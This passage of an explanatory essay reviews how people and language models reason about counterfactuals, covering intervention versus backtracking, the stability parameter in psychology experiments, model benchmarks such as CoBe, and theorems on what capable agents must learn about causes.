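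I think this is the most plausible position for ordinary speech, since it explains why both sentences about the tenth-floor window seem true. It also means a shared causal model is not enough for agreement on counterfactuals, because the model doesn't include the purpose of the question. The philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that historians backtrack, but only to earlier conditions that were likely and consistent with known causal generalisations. A historian and an engineer might therefore read the same sentence about a failed bridge differently out of professional habit.

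The choice also arises when software explains its decisions. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have been enough. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a method that changes only the income. An intervention would also change whatever depends on income, such as savings. Backtracking would consider what might have led to the higher income, such as a longer career, and what else that cause would have affected. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend interventions for applicants who want to know what to do next and suggest backtracking for those who want to understand or contest the decision.

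### What makes people backtrack

Psychologists have tested this with causal structures like the firing squad, in which A causes B and C, and each of those causes D. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reviews the earlier studies. In one, Sloman and Lagnado (2005) told participants that D had definitely occurred. 80% said that D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79% said that A would still have occurred. Both answers follow if an intervention prevents B. The results were almost the same when the researchers used stories with concrete events instead of letters.

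Lance Rips (2010) got different results when he asked people about imaginary mechanical devices, including whether an upstream component would have been operating if a downstream one were not. People often backtracked. Their answers depended on how often the upstream components usually operated, whether a component needed both of its causes or only one, and whether the causes always worked or only usually did. Pearl's procedure can't explain any of these effects.

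Rips and Brian Edwards later used devices with the same structure as the firing squad. Participants backtracked less when asked about B having "failed" than about B having "not operated", perhaps because a failure suggests a fault in B itself. They also backtracked less when causes usually, but not always, worked. If a connection is unreliable, people can explain why B was off without supposing that A was off too.

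Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the studies also differed in the order of their questions. Sloman and Lagnado asked about D before A. Participants in Rips and Edwards's study chose the order themselves and generally started with A. Someone who starts with D can reason that C is still on and will keep D on, without thinking about A, whereas someone who starts with A has to decide why B is off.

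In their first experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues had 40 people answer 72 questions about eight devices, in whatever order they liked. The average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Rips and Edwards's participants. For a fully reliable device in which D needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked when they supposed that B had not operated, and 8 gave the answers that Pearl's procedure produces.

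The second experiment fixed the order in which participants answered. It had 320 participants, 40 in each of eight conditions, and each person judged one device and could not revise an answer. When D needed both B and C and everything was operating, 13 of the people who began with A backtracked and 10 answered as if intervening. Among those who began with D, 5 backtracked and 17 answered as if intervening. When the same device was off and participants supposed that B had operated, 8 of those who began with A backtracked and 10 answered as if intervening, compared with 3 and 16 of those who began with D. The pattern did not hold for a device that was off and in which either B or C could turn on D, where 7 people backtracked when they began with A and 10 when they began with D.

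In each of these conditions, at least 17 of the 40 people gave a set of answers that fitted neither pattern. So even among people who had the same diagram, the same facts and the same order of questions, no single reading of the antecedent was close to universal.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), reanalysed the second experiment. They propose that people tend to treat each answer they give as a fact about the imagined world. Someone who has said that A would have been off will probably conclude that C, and then D, would have been off too. Someone asked about D first has no earlier answer to reason from.

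The researchers compared four models of the participants' judgments, which differed in whether they allowed backtracking and whether they carried earlier answers forward. They fitted each model to seven of the eight conditions and tested it on the eighth. The best model did both. Judging by its scores, it typically assigned a probability of about 58% to the answers people chose, compared with 53% for the model that did neither and 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest partly because each model makes the same prediction for everyone in a condition, and people in the same condition often disagreed.

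## How people taught the same causal model judge counterfactuals

The wording of a question can make it clearer whether to intervene or backtrack. Psychologists have asked people to suppose that they had *observed* something different, which invites backtracking, or that someone had *made* it different. People who have learned the same causal model still disagree, partly because they carry different amounts of the actual situation into the imagined one.

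### The stability parameter

Pearl's procedure carries the context into the imagined world unchanged. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, relax this with their *extended structural model*. Each exogenous variable keeps its actual value with probability s, the *stability parameter*, and otherwise takes a new value drawn from its usual distribution. If s is 1 and the antecedent is an intervention, the model gives the same answers as Pearl's procedure. If s is 0, what actually happened makes no difference, and the question is about typical cases.

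*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. Someone cooks bacon on half of all days. The bacon sets off the detector only if an enabling condition holds, such as there being no strong draught, and the probability that it holds is 0.67. Something else, such as a roommate's cigarette, sets off the detector with a probability of 0.2.

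Today there was bacon, the detector went off and the neighbours were annoyed. On a day with bacon, the detector goes off with a probability of 1 − 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.74. Learning that it went off raises the probability of the enabling condition from 0.67 to 0.67/0.74 = 0.91, and that of another cause from 0.2 to 0.27.

Now let s be 0.5. In the imagined world, each probability is halfway between its usual value and its updated one:

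- Enabling condition: 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.79 (the paper prints 0.78)
- Another cause of the alarm: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.24
- Bacon: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

If we had observed the detector to be silent, the probability of bacon would have been 0.12/(0.12 + 0.19), or 39%. The 0.12 is the probability of bacon and silence together (0.75 × 0.21 × 0.76), which requires both the enabling condition and any other cause to be absent. The 0.19 is the probability of silence without bacon (0.25 × 0.76). If someone had disabled the detector instead, its silence would have been no evidence about bacon, and the probability would have stayed at 75%.

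The same calculation for an observed silence gives 25% when s is 0, 51% when s is 0.75 and 100% when s is 1. People who share the model and the facts can still disagree, as the two gardeners who both backtracked did.

Lucas and Kemp suggest interpreting s by thinking of the imagined world as having split off from ours at some point in the past. The longer ago the split, the smaller s is, because the two worlds have had more time to drift apart. Two people who disagree about when the split happened would then also disagree about s. Lucas and Kemp acknowledge that this interpretation doesn't suit every counterfactual. Lewis's example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" isn't about any particular time.

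### Experiments with imaginary hormones

Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments about imaginary hormones in mice. Of the 111 people who answered the counterfactual questions, they kept the 64 who made no mistakes on checks such as whether hormone A would be present if hormone A were present.

In the simplest experiment, hormones A and B occur independently, each in "a very small number" of mice, which participants took to mean about 10 in 100. Participants judged how likely it was that a mouse with both hormones would still have B if it didn't have A. The answer under Pearl's procedure is 100%, while someone who ignored what was known about this mouse would say 10%. Participants' average answer was 53% when they imagined observing that A was absent, and 72% when they imagined that a special food had prevented A.

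These figures may make people look more like compromisers than they are. Participants answered yes or no and then rated their confidence, and the least confident answers counted as 50%, so uncertainty alone would pull the averages towards 50%. A comparison group, who knew only that a mouse lacked A, put the chance of B at 41% in the observation version, far above 10%. But both counterfactual averages were higher than the comparison group's, so information about the actual mouse did affect people's answers.

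Another experiment tested how people treat chance in counterfactuals. In most mice, hormone C is present exactly when A is, but in a very small number the relation is reversed. Participants judged whether a mouse with A but not C, which must be one of the exceptions, would have had C if it had lacked A. Someone who reran the chance process from scratch would say 10%, while someone who assumed the mouse was still an exception would say yes. The average answer was 59%. It was 67%, not significantly different, when the story named a hormone that made some mice exceptions. People apparently treat chance as a hidden fact about the individual mouse and partly preserve it, even when they don't know what that fact could be.

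Participants did not always imagine the smallest change that would make the counterfactual true. In one story, almost all mice have A, almost all have B, and either is enough to cause C, but one mouse has none of the three. The smallest change that would give this mouse C is to add only A or only B, so each would have a 50% chance of being present. Participants put both chances above 50%, as one would expect if they also considered what most mice are like.

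The average could also be a compromise that no individual makes. In an earlier paper on the model, Lucas and Kemp (2012), in *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning*, raised the possibility that some people always keep the actual context while others always ignore it. Their last experiment in 2015 tested such mixtures. B usually matches A, meaning that both are present or both absent, and C usually matches B. One mouse lacks A and B but has C, so B matches A as usual, but C is an exception. Participants supposed that they had observed B to be present:

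- On Pearl's procedure, A would still be absent. C would be absent too, because it would still fail to match B.
- Someone who ignored the actual mouse would consider both A and C likely, and C the likelier of the two.
- Someone who partly preserved the mouse's peculiarities would consider A likelier than C, because A matched B in this mouse and C didn't.

On average, participants judged A likelier than C. No mixture of the first two kinds of people could produce that result, so at least some individuals must be combining the actual case with what is typical.

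Across the six experiments, the extended structural model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the average answers, with s at 0.53 throughout. The correlation was 0.21 for Pearl's procedure, 0.66 for ignoring the actual case, 0.83 for a mixture of those two, and 0.70 for Lance Rips's model, which allows backtracking but only minimal changes. Pearl's procedure is at a disadvantage because it often implies complete certainty, but even after an allowance for guessing, its errors were more than twice as large as the extended model's. On Rips's own data from 2010, however, the extended model did only about as well as his (0.86 against 0.85), and the 2012 analysis found a different best value of s for those data, 0.77.

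### Forty-seven students and five mice

Lucas and Kemp used one value of s for everyone. Rehder and colleagues collected more judgments from each person to see how much individuals differ. They taught 47 students at New York University about four hormones, where A causes B, and either B or C can cause D. A cause "usually" produces its effect, and the effect is "rarely" present otherwise. The students had to answer all 11 questions about these relationships correctly before they could continue, and they could reread the explanation at any time.

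Each student then made 56 judgments: 23 about mice in general, 22 counterfactual judgments about five particular mice, and 11 about whether D was present or absent because of another hormone. The counterfactual questions all concerned observations. For example, students judged how likely it was that a mouse with all four hormones would have had A if it "had been observed" to lack B.

When Rehder and colleagues fitted the extended structural model to each student separately, the median s was 0.26, about half of Lucas and Kemp's figure. A few students had an s near 0, a few had one above 0.75, and most were in between. For 21% of the students, the best-fitting model ignores the actual mouse and treats every counterfactual as a question about mice in general.

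Averaging hid most of this variation. For the counterfactual judgments, the model's correlation with the students' average answers was about 0.95, but its correlation with individual students' answers averaged only 0.64. Each student answered each question only once, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects lasting differences between students and how much reflects answers that the same student might have changed if asked again.

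Some of the disagreement was about the causal model itself. The students learned the same causal graph and the same words for the strengths of its arrows, but not exact probabilities. Some treated "usually" as almost always, while others took it to mean something much weaker. They also differed over how common A and C were, because they had read only that "some" mice had them. Two students who differ in these ways have different structural causal models, so the argument's first premise is false for them. But Rehder and colleagues used each student's judgments about mice in general to estimate these differences along with s, and s still varied widely between students.

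The students also treated some facts as more fixed than they are in the model. One mouse had A, C and D but not B. If it had lacked C, it might still have had D, because A could have caused B, which could have caused D. The students' average estimate for D was lower than the model's, apparently because they assumed B would still be absent. Rehder and colleagues suggest they assumed this because B seemed to have little to do with C.

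Rehder and colleagues also propose an explanation for s. In their model, the *exogenous sampler*, a person starts from the probable state of the actual background factors and changes them at random, one step at a time. The fewer steps people take, the closer they stay to the actual case, and someone who went on forever would end up ignoring it. This model fitted the answers about as well as Lucas and Kemp's. If the model is right, s depends partly on effort, and a student in a hurry should stay closer to what actually happened. They have yet to test this prediction. If an AI system followed the same process but used far more computation than a person, it would end up agreeing with the students who ignored the actual mouse.

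### Teaching the probabilities too

Researchers can avoid vague words like "usually" by showing people data. In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility*, Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023) showed participants 40 days of data about an imaginary animal, including how many berries it ate each day and whether its blood contained a certain enzyme. They analysed the answers of 207 people who had understood the causal relationship and could reproduce the probabilities reasonably well.

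One group learned that the enzyme makes the animal eat either very little or a great deal. Participants then considered a day when it ate one berry, and rated how many it would have eaten if it had eaten more than one. This group's ratings leaned towards both small and large numbers. Eating one berry suggests that the enzyme was present, and an animal with the enzyme might just as easily have eaten a great deal.

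A second group saw data with the same correlations but learned that eating affects the enzyme, not the other way round. Their ratings showed this pattern weakly or not at all. The difference is good evidence that people use causal models when they imagine alternatives.

The extended structural model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average ratings, but the model needed two stability parameters. The best values were 0.64 for the enzyme and 0.09 for everything else that affected the animal's appetite. Participants mostly kept the enzyme as it was and let the other influences vary, so agreeing with them would require knowing how stable they considered each background factor. Quillien and colleagues also report that ratings varied among individuals, and suggest that each person imagined only a few cases.

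### Similarity and plausibility

Agreeing about which imagined events are closest to reality could help people choose the same alternatives. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) tested whether imagined events seem more plausible when they seem more similar to what happened. They asked 44 people to recall events from their own lives, such as tripping over a backpack in a lecture hall, and to imagine a better or worse version, such as jumping over the backpack. Participants later rated each imagined event for plausibility and similarity to the memory.

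Ratings of similarity and plausibility had a correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for how easy the event was to imagine. Similarity therefore matters, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in plausibility. Participants also judged similarity for themselves, so the result is no reason to think that two people would rank the same events in the same order.

### Choosing one cause among several

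The alternatives people imagine also affect what they single out as the cause of an event. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives an example in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist then has nothing to write with. People tend to say the professor caused the problem when only assistants are allowed to take pens, but they are less inclined to say so when professors are allowed to take them too. In both versions, the receptionist would have had a pen if either person had not taken one.

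Icard and colleagues explain this by supposing that people more readily imagine what is normal, meaning either common or permitted. When people imagine the professor leaving the pen, they check whether the problem would still have arisen. When they imagine the professor taking it, they check whether this would have been enough to cause the problem if other things had been different. Icard and colleagues take the strength of a cause to be the average of the two results, weighted by how readily people imagine each possibility.

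Let p be the probability of imagining that the professor takes a pen, and q the probability of imagining that the assistant does. The problem occurs only if both take a pen, so the professor's causal strength is (1 − p) × 1 + p × q. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, the strength is 0.99. If the rules are reversed, so that p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, it is 0.19.

When either of two causes would have been enough alone, the formula reduces to p, so the *normal* event should seem more of a cause. Two experiments by Icard and colleagues confirmed this. A wish to blame rule-breakers could explain the answers about the pens, but not why the effect reverses.

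People's own moral norms matter too. Icard and colleagues cite a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong in which people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what someone's actions had caused.

Evidence suggests that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes experiments in which participants watched one ball hit another, which then went through a gate or missed it. When participants were asked whether the first ball had caused the second to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements went to where the second ball would have gone without the collision. The figure was 8% when they were asked only about the outcome.

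Quillien and Lucas (2023) studied causal judgments in games where everyone could see the exact odds, in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn has 20 balls, with 1 coloured ball in the first urn, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. When the player drew three coloured balls, participants gave the most credit for the win to the draw from the second urn. When the player drew coloured balls from the first two urns and a black ball from the third, they gave the most credit to the draw from the first.

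According to Quillien and Lucas, people imagine rounds that are likely and close to the actual one, and pick the draw that best predicts winning across those rounds. In many of the rounds they imagine for the first game, the urn with one coloured ball gives a black ball and the urn with 19 gives a coloured one, so the result depends on the urn with 10. In the second game, they often keep the black ball from the urn with 19. The player then needs coloured balls from both other urns, so the result usually depends on the urn with one coloured ball. The best value of s across these experiments was 0.73.

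Individuals still varied a great deal. In the first game, the average rating for the urn with one coloured ball was 5.5 on a nine-point scale, with a standard deviation of 3. These participants had correctly answered questions about the rules and the odds, so vague descriptions of probability can't explain the spread, although people may have used the scale differently. Quillien and Lucas note that a rational agent could in principle know the complete causal model and have no intuition about which factor was more of a cause.

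### Agreeing with the average person

People's judgments about a counterfactual vary, so an AI system could match the average and still disagree with many people. Suppose an AI system knew the smoke-detector probabilities exactly and used the students' median s of 0.26. It would put the chance of bacon at 32%. A person who ignored what happened would say 25%, and one with an s of 0.75 would say 51%. The AI system's answer would fall between theirs, but it would still be 19 percentage points below the second person's.

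A high correlation with average human answers is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would agree with any particular person. A more informative test would measure whether the system disagrees with individuals more than they disagree with one another.

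## How language models' counterfactual judgments compare with people's

*CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,377 short stories, asking each model to rewrite a story as it would have gone if one thing had been different. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro gave an acceptable rewrite 55.7% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Five smaller open models scored between 34% and 48%. The first three were their companies' flagship models in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

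These scores look low, but they measure agreement with Pearl's procedure, and people do not always follow that procedure either.

### Scoring the rewrites

An event is *downstream* of a change if the change affects it, directly or through other events. A rewrite had to pass every check that applied to its story:

- Events that are not downstream stay as they were.
- Events that are downstream change.
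- Connecting words still fit. If the servers stay cool, they do so "despite" the heatwave, not "due to" it.
- Quantities move in the right direction.
- Unstated background facts stay the same. If someone walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 6 pm instead of 8 am, the sun should be behind her.

Models failed the first check more often than the second or third, which means they tended to change things that the antecedent could not have affected.

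Claude Opus 4.7 scored the rewrites, although it was also one of the models tested. To check its verdicts, three experts judged 100 rewrites and were unanimous on 65. Claude agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the other 23 cases, it rejected a rewrite that the majority had accepted. Raghavan and colleagues attribute this to Claude's wider knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and stricter standards for grammar. Still, their figures imply that a majority of the experts accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites, while Claude accepted only 48. If Claude differed from the experts at the same rates on all the rewrites, the experts would have accepted about 70% of those by the flagship models.

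### The missing fracture

In one story, a surgeon sees a clear fracture in a patient's left femur, so he schedules surgery. The staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. What would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead?

In the expected answer, the surgeon recommends physiotherapy despite the broken bone, and the baffled staff report him to the hospital's medical board. In Claude Opus 4.7's version, the patient has an inflamed soft tissue injury instead of a broken bone, and the staff process the referral as usual. This version would be useless to someone who wanted a case study for teaching staff when to report a colleague.

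One explanation is that Claude has the wrong causal model. It might treat the recommendation as affecting the bone, or know only that physiotherapy and intact bones tend to go together. Another is that Claude has the right model and backtracks, reasoning that surgeons recommend physiotherapy when nothing is broken, so if this one had recommended it, the scan would probably have shown an intact bone.

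Raghavan and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation. They think language models often answer a question about association, namely what usually accompanies a recommendation of physiotherapy. But such answers don't rule out a correct causal model, because someone who backtracks with a stability parameter of 0, and so ignores the actual patient, would also describe a typical physiotherapy case.

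Another of Claude's failures looks more like backtracking. In the original story, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the alloy fractures during forging. Asked what would have happened had the alloy not fractured, Claude wrote that the carbon content was within optimal limits, the steel was ductile and the alloy held. This answer follows the original causal chain step by step, which suggests backtracking but doesn't prove it. Texts about good steel often mention its carbon content, so association alone could have produced the same sentence.

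A mistaken causal model is a more plausible explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewrite of a story about an astronomer, Professor Vance. He has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. In Gemini's rewrite, he listens to a symphony and the sky stays clear. But Gemini may have treated "whenever" as a rule of the story.

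Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one story, Alonso is bad at backgammon, but he rolls good dice and wins. Asked to suppose that he had been good at backgammon and lost, Claude said his dice would have been bad. Raghavan and colleagues count this as an error because skill doesn't affect luck, and suggest that he could have lost to a brilliant opponent instead. But that answer also explains the loss by changing an earlier condition, one that the story doesn't mention.

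### How to tell a wrong model from a different reading

Raghavan and colleagues worded every request in three ways and found almost no difference in the scores. They conclude that the models failed because they cannot reason counterfactually, not because they misread the question. However, none of the wordings specifies whether to backtrack. "Had the alloy not fractured" leaves open whether something intervened at the last moment or the steel was better to begin with. A model that consistently backtracked would therefore fail all three versions.

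The experts' verdicts don't settle the matter either. Their instructions described the change as an external intervention and required them to reject any rewrite that altered events not downstream of it. One worked example showed a rewrite being rejected because it changed the weather before the event in question. The experts were therefore applying Pearl's reading, so their verdicts don't show how they would have judged without those instructions. CoBe also has no scores for rewrites written by people. Since people often backtracked in the experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues, many might fail CoBe's first check too.

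A better experiment would ask about the same fracture in different ways:

| Question | Wrong causal model | Right model, but backtracks when the wording allows |
|---|---|---|
| Had the surgeon recommended physiotherapy, would the bone have been broken? | No | No |
| Had you read in the notes that he recommended physiotherapy, would you have expected a broken bone? | No | No |
| Had a clerk sent the patient to physiotherapy by mistake, would the bone have been broken? | No | Yes |

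The clerk's mistake distinguishes the two explanations because it gives the patient physiotherapy without giving the surgeon a different reason to recommend it. A system that associates physiotherapy with intact bones, regardless of why the patient gets it, would still conclude that the bone wasn't broken, while a system that understands why surgeons recommend physiotherapy would conclude that it was. Researchers should ask people the same questions, without a scoring guide, and compare how often people and language models backtrack.

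They could also state which facts to hold fixed. Halpern and Pass show that, in their framework, changing this choice alone can allow or forbid backtracking. If the failures disappeared once the scan was described as unchanged in the request, a different reading of the question would be the likelier cause, though a language model that had the causes wrong might also follow the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that language models do better when the causes are explicit. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes preliminary tests with prompts that spell out which event leads to which and when. Some models' answers often matched those people reach by imagining alternatives, and rephrasing the prompts made little difference.

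### The right model and the wrong answer

A system can also have the right causal model, read the question as intended and make a mistake in working out the answer. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, tested this with computer programs and arithmetic problems, which leave little doubt about the equations or the intended reading. Here is one of their problems:

- Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each. He gets 14% off the trays, but there is also a service fee for each tray. The total is $353.88. What would it have been had he ordered 11 trays, with all else unchanged?

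The fee is an exogenous value, so Pearl's first step is to infer it. Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3 of the bill is the fee, which must be 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 after the discount, plus $5.50 in fees, for a total of $648.78.

A second version of the problem states that the fee is 50 cents but is otherwise the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from having to infer the fee. GPT-4o answered 93% of problems correctly when the fee was stated and 69% when it had to infer the fee. Llama-3.3-70B answered 95% and 82% correctly. On the programming problems, Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25% to 40% for strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, when they had to infer a hidden value.

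The programs could be much harder than the catering problem. Some had three hidden inputs. Sometimes several hidden values fitted what had happened, so a complete answer had to list every possible result. With three hidden inputs, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers 42% of the time. In their written reasoning, models sometimes tried every hidden value in turn, or called the problem too complex and assumed a value such as 3, which in effect discards the evidence about the actual case.

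Training can reduce these errors. Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding correct answers to programming problems with hidden values. Its score for exactly correct answers on new problems of the same type rose from 14% to 68%, and it also improved on word problems like Ravi's. But on programs with a kind of loop absent from the training problems, its score rose only from 3% to 8%.

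In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split counterfactual reasoning into stages and gave models the correct answers to the earlier stages. Models were good at drawing causal graphs, mostly scoring above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and spurious arrows. They were worse at predicting counterfactual outcomes, even when given the correct graph. On the same scale, GPT-5 scored 0.88 on everyday "what if" questions and 0.69 on writing computer code.

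Correct graphs paired with wrong predictions are weak evidence that the models understand causes but can't reason from them. The graph test was easy, because the models already had information on which variable was the treatment, which was the outcome and which lay between them, and the arrows follow a standard pattern. A correct graph also doesn't supply the equations, so a wrong prediction may still come from a wrong causal model.

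Other formal tests have produced lower scores. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used causal questions about things with nonsense names, so models could not rely on what they knew about real causes. Most models did about as well as random guessing.

### Causes that nobody mentioned

The problem about Ravi states that there is a fee, but everyday descriptions rarely list every influence, and people and language models seem to make different assumptions about the rest. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students who had taken part in an earlier experiment. The students and the models judged how likely one event in a story was, given information about the others. Each story described two independent causes of the same effect, in a setting such as the weather or the economy.

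The stories gave no exact probabilities, so the questions had no single correct answers. Dettki and colleagues instead worked out which probabilities best explained each set of judgments. These included the *strength* of a cause, or how likely it is to produce the effect by itself, and the *background probability*, or how likely the effect is when neither cause is present.

Most language models treated the stated causes as stronger than the students did, and gave less weight to unmentioned causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost as if each stated cause always produced its effect and nothing else could. A few models instead gave unmentioned causes even more weight than the students did.

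This difference is in the exogenous part of the causal model. In the earlier smoke-detector example, the exogenous variables are the condition that lets bacon set off the detector and the other possible causes of the alarm. The first has a probability of 0.67, which is bacon's causal strength, and the second has a probability of 0.2, which is the background probability. A person and a language model could accept the same graph and equation but assign different probabilities to these variables.

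That would change their counterfactual judgments. Suppose there was bacon today and the detector went off. With the probabilities above, Pearl's procedure gives a 27% chance that it would have gone off without the bacon, because something else may also have been setting it off. A reasoner who thinks that bacon always sets off the detector and that nothing else can would say that it certainly would not have gone off. Dettki and colleagues did not ask counterfactual questions, but people and models that differ in this way should disagree about many of them.

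The students also showed less *explaining away*, the tendency to think one cause less likely after learning that another was present. When they knew that the effect had occurred, their estimate for one cause was only about 10 percentage points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. The drop was much larger for most language models. The students' small drop may be partly reasonable, though psychologists usually treat it as a bias. If each cause occurs half the time, a perfect reasoner who ignores unmentioned causes and assumes the stated ones always produce the effect would lower the estimate by 50 points. One who used the smoke detector's probabilities for both causes would lower it by 23.

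Unmentioned causes of this kind don't fully explain the students' answers. Unlike most language models, the students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other when they knew nothing about the effect, even though the story presented the two causes as independent.

The gap may come partly from a misunderstanding of the task. The prompts did not say whether to consider causes that the story left out, so a student may think about real weather while a language model may assume the story includes everything relevant. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Adding a sentence such as "other things can also cause this" to the prompts would test it. If the gap then closed, the models and the students would have differed in their assumptions about the story, not about the world.

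### Who is to blame for the box?

People and language models can also agree on every counterfactual but use counterfactuals differently. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues described a game show to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025). Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each applies a force equal to their strength (the most force they can apply) times their effort (from 0% to 100%). The box rises if their combined force is at least its weight.

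Suppose the box weighs 8. A strong contestant (strength 10) makes 30% effort and a weak one (strength 4) makes 75% effort, so each applies a force of 3, and the box stays down. Who is more to blame?

The strong contestant hardly tried, and could have lifted the box with 50% effort without any more effort from the weak contestant. The weak contestant could not have made the difference even with full effort, since their combined force would have been only 4 + 3 = 7. Someone who looks only at force would miss this difference and blame them equally.

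When both contestants applied the same force, people put more blame on the stronger one, who had made less effort, while the language models blamed the two about equally. When both made the same effort, people blamed them about equally, while the models put more blame on the weaker one, who had applied less force.

Xiang and colleagues compared these answers with several formulas. People's answers best matched an average of each contestant's effort and the probability that the outcome would have changed if that contestant had tried more or less hard. This average had a correlation of 0.92 with people's judgments of blame after failures and 0.90 with their judgments of credit after successes. Force alone best matched the answers of all three language models. Its correlations with GPT-4's judgments were 0.71 for blame and 0.82 for credit.

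The same team tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba in *Actual or counterfactual?*. The models differed from people mainly in their judgments about failure. Larger models matched people's judgments of blame more closely, but force still best explained the judgments of most of them. All these models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The prompts gave the strength, effort and force of both contestants and the weight of the box, so the models had enough information to work out what would have happened. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at counterfactuals, or may not treat them as relevant to blame. They did not ask the models directly whether the team would have succeeded had one contestant tried harder. A model that answered this correctly and still blamed both contestants equally would agree with people about the counterfactual but not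 about responsibility.

### Testing a system that does share the human model

None of these studies established that a language model shared people's causal model before comparing its counterfactuals with theirs. A system that shared their model would have the same causal strengths and background probabilities, so the difference that Dettki and colleagues found could not arise. If it also calculated reliably, it would solve the problem about Ravi. It might still remove the fracture from the surgeon's story, because a shared model doesn't determine whether to backtrack.

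For the same reason, a perfect score on CoBe would not show that a system agrees with people. Developers could train a model to hold everything upstream of the antecedent fixed, and it would disagree with anyone who backtracks.

The experiment by Rehder and colleagues on imaginary hormones allows a more direct test, because they estimated each student's probabilities as well as the stability parameter. Researchers could ask a language model the same questions, find the students whose probabilities were closest to the model's, and compare their counterfactual answers with the model's. Different probabilities could not explain any disagreement that remained. Researchers could then check whether the model disagreed with these students more than equally well-matched students disagreed with each other.

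## Whether an AI would come to make the remaining choices as people do

A person and an AI system that use the same variables can still differ over the equations, which facts to hold fixed, which intervention an antecedent describes, and whether to backtrack. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect agreement only on the variables. Whether the AI system would make the other choices as people do depends on whether its tasks or training push it to, and that pressure is much stronger for some choices than for others.

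### What an agent must learn in order to succeed

Several theorems show that capable agents must learn a lot about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on them, so to treat them well she must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments of the kind they study, an agent that makes good decisions after every such change must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

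Agents that stay in one environment need less causal knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions. But if two features of the environment are correlated at any given moment, the agent may never need to know which affects the other.

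*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this to agents that perform well only on average and sometimes choose at random. The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent must bet on whether ten attempts will bring more than k successes. A good bettor bets yes when k is 5 and no when k is 8. The value of k at which the agent switches shows roughly what chance of success it is acting on, so an agent that bets well on many such questions must have the right probabilities.

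All these results cover only interventional distributions. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not, in general, determine what would have happened in a single case under a different action, except in an environment where each action always has the same result. Richens and Everitt suggest that the causal models capable agents learn could support formal definitions of harm, but their theorem guarantees only that the agents learn a graph and its probabilities. The definition of harm discussed below also needs the model's equations.

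For a one-off illness, an AI doctor gains nothing from a correct belief about how a patient would have fared under the treatment she didn't get, because none of its results depend on that belief. But experiments can correct some beliefs about what would have happened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* discusses which counterfactual distributions are *realizable*, meaning that physical operations can produce samples from them. For example, researchers could ask patients whether they want a drug and then assign it at random. This would show how those who wanted the drug would have fared, on average, without it, but it wouldn't show both outcomes for any one patient.

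Nayebi also finds that two agents' memories must draw the same distinctions if both agents perform almost perfectly on the same tasks and neither remembers more than those tasks require. The agents can still differ on distinctions that no task tests. The same reasoning suggests that an AI system would come to share human views about the outcomes of untried actions only if its training rewarded it for matching those views.

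### What human text and everyday tasks can teach

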